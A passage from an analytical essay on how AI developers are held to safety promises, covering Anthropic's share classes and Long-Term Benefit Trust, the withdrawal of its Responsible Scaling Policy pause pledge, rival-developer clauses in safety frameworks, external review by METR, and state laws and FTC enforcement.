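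Investors found the failsafe reassuring. During the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. He had good reason to say so, because few people will invest billions in a company that a handful of trustees might destroy. But if the trustees can never surprise the investors, they can't do much that the investors would oppose, and the public should trust the trustees correspondingly less.

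### One share with 50.1% of the votes

The balance of power changed when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but together no more than 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
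| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Class F is a single share, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. The seven founders each have one vote on how to use it, and if four agree, they decide any general question, whatever the other shareholders want. If no majority of founders agrees, the share's votes follow the split among the Class A votes. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before.

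This arrangement separates the founders' votes from their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and keep his say over the controlling vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings, which total about 1.7 billion Class A shares combined, or roughly a tenth of the company. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November. At that price, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, and giving away 80% would leave about $4 billion. The pledge makes the founders less dependent on the share price, but unlike the trustees, they are not disinterested.

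Anthropic's founders can't choose most of its directors, because the trust does that. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely for his newsletter thezvi, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes are therefore those who have pledged the most, which should make them less likely to overrule the trust for the sake of their own wealth. They still have a reason to care about the share price, since a higher price means more money for the charities they chose.

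At Anthropic, the power of release belongs partly to the people the trust is supposed to watch. The founders include the chief executive and his sister, Daniela Amodei, the president, who run the company that employs the other voters. In 2023 OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive against the board, though they had no formal right to overrule it. Anthropic has given its staff a formal part in a similar decision. If the founders need the employees' votes, a staff that trusted the trustees could protect them by withholding those votes.

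Selling shares to the public may have given the founders and employees one more reason not to override the trust. A listed American company has to announce the results of shareholder votes and changes to its charter within days. An override would therefore probably take place in view of customers, regulators and the press, and so carry what Lohmann calls an audience cost.

The founders' share isn't permanent. If fewer than three of the seven remain members of its holding company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. The company then redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Until then, as few as two people could direct 50.1% of the votes, because two are a majority of three. After the transition, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms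 so that a hostile buyer can't replace all the directors at once, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

The trust's share does not expire, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The arrangement therefore restricts the founders' successors more than the founders, which fits Seip's view of constitutions. This may be sensible if the founders care more about safety than their successors will. But the founders are running the company now, while it builds systems it says could be catastrophic, and the public has to rely mainly on their character.

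Who sits on the trust will matter more as the founders leave. Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. The other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not one for AI safety. Bernanke at least has experience making decisions that the politicians who appointed him might dislike. But judging whether an AI system is safe to release takes technical knowledge, and trustees who lack it will depend on what the company's staff tell them.

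### Companies without a guardian

Most AI developers have no body of this kind. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds special shares that give him most of the votes, so he can cancel any safety promise the company makes and no other shareholder can stop him. For years, Meta resisted activist shareholders' attempts to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over the issue.

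Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a status much like Delaware's public benefit corporation. The company dropped that status in May 2024 and needed no approval from a trustee or attorney general to do so. The change became widely known only in August 2025, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. xAI is now part of SpaceX, where a share sale in 2026 also concentrated power in his hands.

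When one person controls a company, it is at least clear whom to blame if the company breaks its word. A trust or foundation that looks independent but can't stop anything might reassure people more than it should, much as the chemical industry's Responsible Care program may have made polluting firms look clean. But someone who wants to stop a dangerous release at OpenAI or Anthropic can try to persuade people other than the chief executive, whereas at Meta it would be very hard to stop one without Zuckerberg's agreement.

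### Too little or too much?

Lawyers disagree about how bodies like these fail, but the more common worry is that they yield to financial pressure. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, wrote after the OpenAI crisis that even creative structures would "struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much investment. "Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance", a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, made a similar argument about employees paid in equity. It called them "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the company's social mission, and concluded that a drift towards profit might be inevitable.

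This could happen in several ways without anybody dismissing a guarantor. Investors who provide money in stages can ask for fewer safety measures before the next stage, and so can a technology company that supplies the computers. A founder whom the business can't replace can threaten to leave. SoftBank's terms for OpenAI worked like the pressure from staged investment, and Altman's supporters used something like the founder's threat.

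Fried and Reiter accept that guarantors may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. Nobody can pay a director according to how much he benefits humanity, because nobody can measure that benefit well enough. If nobody can dismiss him either, he may act recklessly and even damage his own cause. Fried and Reiter call such people "agents without principals". In their account, OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the investors in 2023 and set back the mission, because Altman returned stronger and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competitors.

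Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that gave guarantors power over investors while pursuing a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Patagonia and Bosch have owners with a mission but no outside investors to object. The missions of the foundations behind Novo Nordisk and Hershey rarely conflict with profit. Of the three, only Anthropic let investors remove the guarantors, and Fried and Reiter suggest that this "kill switch" may be why it had avoided a similar crisis. They admit that it also makes Anthropic's trustees more likely to do too little to protect the mission.

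This warning is useful, but it rests on two failures, and it isn't clear that too much guarantor power caused either. (Fried also disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes.) At Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI, the guarantors made a bold decision and then lost because someone else could act without them. OpenAI's investors were in real danger for five days, but within two years the company was worth almost six times as much. The directors might have done better with more power to enforce their decision, or with a better explanation of it. The OpenAI case also supports Tallarita, since people with money at stake reversed the decision in less than a week.

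The kill switch affects the trustees even if nobody uses it. Trustees who expect an override may yield in advance, like the central banker in Lohmann's model. For example, they might not ask the directors to delay a very profitable AI system.

When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, a large majority of stockholders held the power to override the trustees. The prospectus complicates their argument, because public investors can now do little with their votes while the founders keep their share. These investors have to hope that the founders and employees would use the override on their behalf, and Anthropic warns in the filing that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests. The override therefore protects investors less than Fried and Reiter described, because a founder who agrees with the trustees might let them do something costly that ordinary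 shareholders would have stopped.

For people outside these companies, the governance structures of OpenAI and Anthropic have opposite weaknesses. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a particular release, but it belongs to a board whose members largely also sit on the company's own board. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company and don't sit on its board, but they can act only by changing its directors, and the founders and employees may overrule them. A committee with OpenAI's powers and members as independent as Anthropic's trustees would be stronger than either, especially if weakening it required an outside official's consent.

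Even that committee would control only its own company. Fried and Reiter think guarantors at one or two firms will do little good, because rivals without them will rush to take any profitable opportunity those firms give up. They predict few companies will choose to install guarantors whom investors can't remove, and advise regulators not to count on it.

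## What has become of AI developers' written safety pledges?

Anthropic made a similar argument about careless rivals when it withdrew the best-known safety pledge in the industry. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first frontier safety framework, an AI developer's published policy on which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's central promise, which remained in the policy until February 2026, was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its technology.

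### A promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) sorted AI systems into safety levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its system at the time, at level 2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 system would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Each level required its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to stop training or delay a release whenever it couldn't put them in place in time.

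To detect the danger, Anthropic also planned to test a system after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It intended the tests to give a warning while a system was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the danger level. A system just below the warning level at one test would therefore still be below the danger level at the next, by a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

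In a footnote, Anthropic refused to treat other companies' dangerous systems as an excuse for its own. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, it described the pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

Anthropic kept the power to release itself from its pledge. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto. The policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. Anthropic would then consult governments and explain its decision publicly as far as it could. The public, whom the pledge was meant to protect, had no say in either procedure.

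### From a pause to a report

Anthropic first used this power for smaller changes. In October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, according to its change log. In May 2025, the same month it began applying level 3 safeguards, it dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its level 3 security standard. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4 before it first trained a level 3 system, but Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined those standards.

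Each of these changes was public, and some were sensible. They resemble the small cuts to the central banker's penalty in Jensen's model, where a government always loses little by making the first small change. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or release dangerous systems without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training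 AI models", as Futurism reported.

In place of the pause, Anthropic put four things:

- Recommendations for the whole industry, which include most of the stronger safeguards it had once promised to adopt alone.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic said were not "hard commitments" but which it would openly grade itself on.
- Risk Reports every three to six months, covering its released systems and some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that rivals are creating anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report.
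- A promise to delay in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in building a system that could greatly speed up research. The other is when all its closest competitors can show that they have the risks under control and it can't yet match them.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition has been met. It kept the safeguards already in place.

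Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewer. By version 3.4 of the policy, in July, the company had also promised to disclose every redaction in its public reports and to "strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover. But it had narrowed the guaranteed readership of the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

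The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy still propose amendments, and the board still approves them after consulting the trust. When the board approved version 3.0, the trust had not yet chosen most of the board's members. The trust's new powers come from the policy, so the board could remove them by amending it.

### Was the pause ever a commitment?

According to Semafor, a board member said the new approach was more flexible than "tying" Anthropic "to the mast". Holden Karnofsky, a staff member who led the rewrite, used almost the same phrase in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. He added that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that he had never thought of a voluntary pause as one of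 its main aims. He wanted a policy that would push a company to work urgently on safety and give regulators something to copy.

He thinks the policy did some of this. Anthropic needed work from many departments to defend against people who try to trick its systems into helping with biological weapons, and he doubts it would have done that work without the policy. But the policy's higher levels seemed to require protecting its systems against theft by foreign states, which he thought impossible in the time available without slowing down, perhaps for years.

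Karnofsky also argues that the threat of a pause was distorting the company's judgement. A finding that a system had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have been very damaging to Anthropic, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. The factories in Gujarat that chose their own pollution auditors had the same incentive. He is right that a heavy penalty is dangerous when the party facing it also decides whether it applies. Anthropic could have let someone else decide, but it removed the penalty instead.

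Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. He compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. He also said people had relied on the pledge. When some told him that the United States had to build powerful AI before China, he objected that China would steal it, and they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this.

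Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Habryka had quoted, replied that he had been responding to a different complaint, that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. He said the policy did make this clear, and that whether Anthropic might later change those conditions was a separate question. He added that he had always expected such policies to work by becoming regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely.

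Hubinger is right about the text, but Habryka's objection is about what outsiders could rely on. Rosati's problem of telling release from breach hardly arises here, because Anthropic announced the change before it needed to pause. Anthropic broke none of its written rules, but people who had planned on a pause were no better off than if it had broken one, and its employees had encouraged some of them to plan on a pause.

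Karnofsky denies that the company could revise the policy at any time, noting that he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year. This is some evidence that a public promise is hard to cancel even when nobody can forbid it, though the difficulty was evidently not enough to save the pledge to pause.

Habryka didn't want Anthropic to keep the old policy either. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him calling it "obviously unworkable" and saying that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had never believed in the policy and asked others to learn from this. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay asked where Yudkowsky had called it empty beforehand.

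Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the pledge's exception, which would have tempted it to understate the danger. They thought withdrawing the pledge openly was more honest, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they worry that other companies will use the withdrawal as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also point out that Anthropic could have promised a minimum safety staff or budget, which would cost little and which it could maintain whatever its rivals did.

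### Clauses about rivals

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and helped invent these policies, had recommended an exception for cases where competitors were reckless from the start. In its version, a company that used the exception would have to tell its employees, board and the government that its work was no longer safe. The clauses that developers adopted vary considerably.

| Framework | What would let the developer lower its safeguards | What it must do first |
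|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case publicly, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
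| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | No set steps |

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the four, since it requires a public announcement and sets a minimum level of safeguards. But the least careful rival determines that minimum. Suppose safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's stood at 8 when a competitor released a dangerous system with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. The clause also requires that the change not add much to the overall risk, but this condition becomes easier to meet as the competitor becomes more dangerous.

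OpenAI's management decides whether the conditions are met, though the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can still stop a release. Google DeepMind's framework describes some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, which the company may not follow if other developers don't. Anthropic took the same position a year later.

### Scoring the promises of 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues checked whether companies had kept an earlier set of promises. They scored the 15 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023, and Apple, which signed in 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each company on what it had published up to the end of 2024. They agreed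 on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They scored best on labelling AI-made images and sound, where 14 got full marks, but several of those 14 make no images or sound and so had nothing to label.

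These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The wording was also so vague that Wang and colleagues had to decide what counted as meeting a commitment. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though its encrypted messages make abuse harder to detect.

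The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because the study doesn't compare the signatories with other companies or with their own earlier behaviour. King and Lenox made both comparisons in their study of the chemical industry's programme. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises on what they did to keep each one.

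Any of the companies could release itself from the 2023 commitments by ignoring them, since there was no penalty and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. The next administration left the commitments in place when it rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but they do little to bind the companies if the White House no longer asks about them.

### Reviewers who can see inside

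Outside evaluators who see a company's internal data can check much more. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on such data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI assistance with research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

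Five days later, Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In February Karnofsky had written that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to argue that its current models were still below the threshold, or else meet security standards that Karnofsky thought it could not meet without slowing down. Under the new one, it has to work on the relevant goals in its roadmap and publish its reasoning. It has to delay only if it judges that it has a clear lead or that its closest competitors are safer.

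Anthropic's policy also sets terms for outside reviewers. An organization that reviews a Risk Report can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The individual reviewers can't have close personal ties to anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers see the report with only legally necessary redactions. They can't reveal confidential information, but they may publish their disagreements and criticize the company's conduct, including its redactions.

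The public sees less than METR does, because Anthropic may remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger public safety. METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, and outsiders can't easily reject the reason, since the policy is about the danger of a fast race. But it leaves readers to take METR's word about the evidence. In the Indian villages, by contrast, the monitors could tell the neighbours exactly how much a saver had put away.

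METR is also less distant from Anthropic than an auditor whom a regulator picks at random, as in Gujarat. Anthropic thanked it, under its earlier name of ARC Evals, for substantial advice on the 2023 policy. By long-standing practice, METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Karnofsky raises the subtler problem that Anthropic's employees have a lot of money to give away and may become major donors to the kind of nonprofit that could review their employer.

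METR can only report what it finds, so Anthropic can be released from its commitments without METR's permission. Anthropic can also decline to invite METR back, although the trust can require some review as long as the board leaves that power in the policy.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leading American developers made new voluntary commitments to President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

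Pledges with dates and auditors are an improvement on the promises of 2023, since anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and each will choose its own, an arrangement that led to widespread false reports in Gujarat.

The accord is voluntary, so a company can release itself by leaving, though that would annoy an administration that buys its products and could regulate it. The White House can also release everyone by moving the deadlines or writing weak standards. Judging by DeMarzo and colleagues' model, self-regulation works about as well as the threat of government regulation behind it, and here that threat depends on how much one president continues to care.

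### Laws that make companies follow their own rules

State laws are harder to escape than voluntary pledges. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

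A written safety pledge can now be legally binding in California, but the developer still writes it. The state's law, SB 53, penalizes a developer for breaking its framework but lets it change the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic has also separated its voluntary promises from its legal duties. It meets the requirements of laws like SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't automatically break the law. It might still be risky, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks.

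New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers of the same size but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law is the first state law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

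The fines are too small to work like the bond in the faulty-product example. Even the smallest company covered by these laws earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than a day's revenue. A pause of several months would cost far more than the fine. The laws probably matter more because they force companies to disclose incidents and a lawsuit by a state attracts attention.

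A developer can't cancel these duties itself, but the attorney general can choose not to sue, the state legislature can repeal the law, and Congress could replace all three laws with a weaker national one. Lobbying for any of these outcomes takes time and is at least partly visible.

### Broken promises as deception

Consumer-protection law may cover promises that no AI law mentions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which include statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It has often treated companies' privacy policies as promises covered by this rule.

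Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, told customers that it wouldn't share their personal information, then rented it to marketers anyway. It later rewrote its policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. In a 2004 settlement, it gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The case suggests that a company can't escape a promise by amending it after customers have acted on it.

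This law is harder to apply to safety pledges. Anthropic's policy always included a procedure for changing it, so the company could argue that no reasonable reader took the promise to pause as permanent. The FTC would also have to show that the pause, which would have protected the public, mattered to people buying a chatbot subscription. A false statement of fact, such as a claim to have run safety tests that never took place, would be much easier to prosecute than a change of plan.

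In October 2026 the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC has not announced any findings.

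Neither company can end the inquiry by rewriting a policy, but the commissioners can drop it or settle. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can now dismiss them at will, so he can relax both the White House accord and federal enforcement of consumer law. Private citizens can't sue under the federal statute, but if the FTC dropped the inquiry, the states could still bring cases under their own consumer laws.
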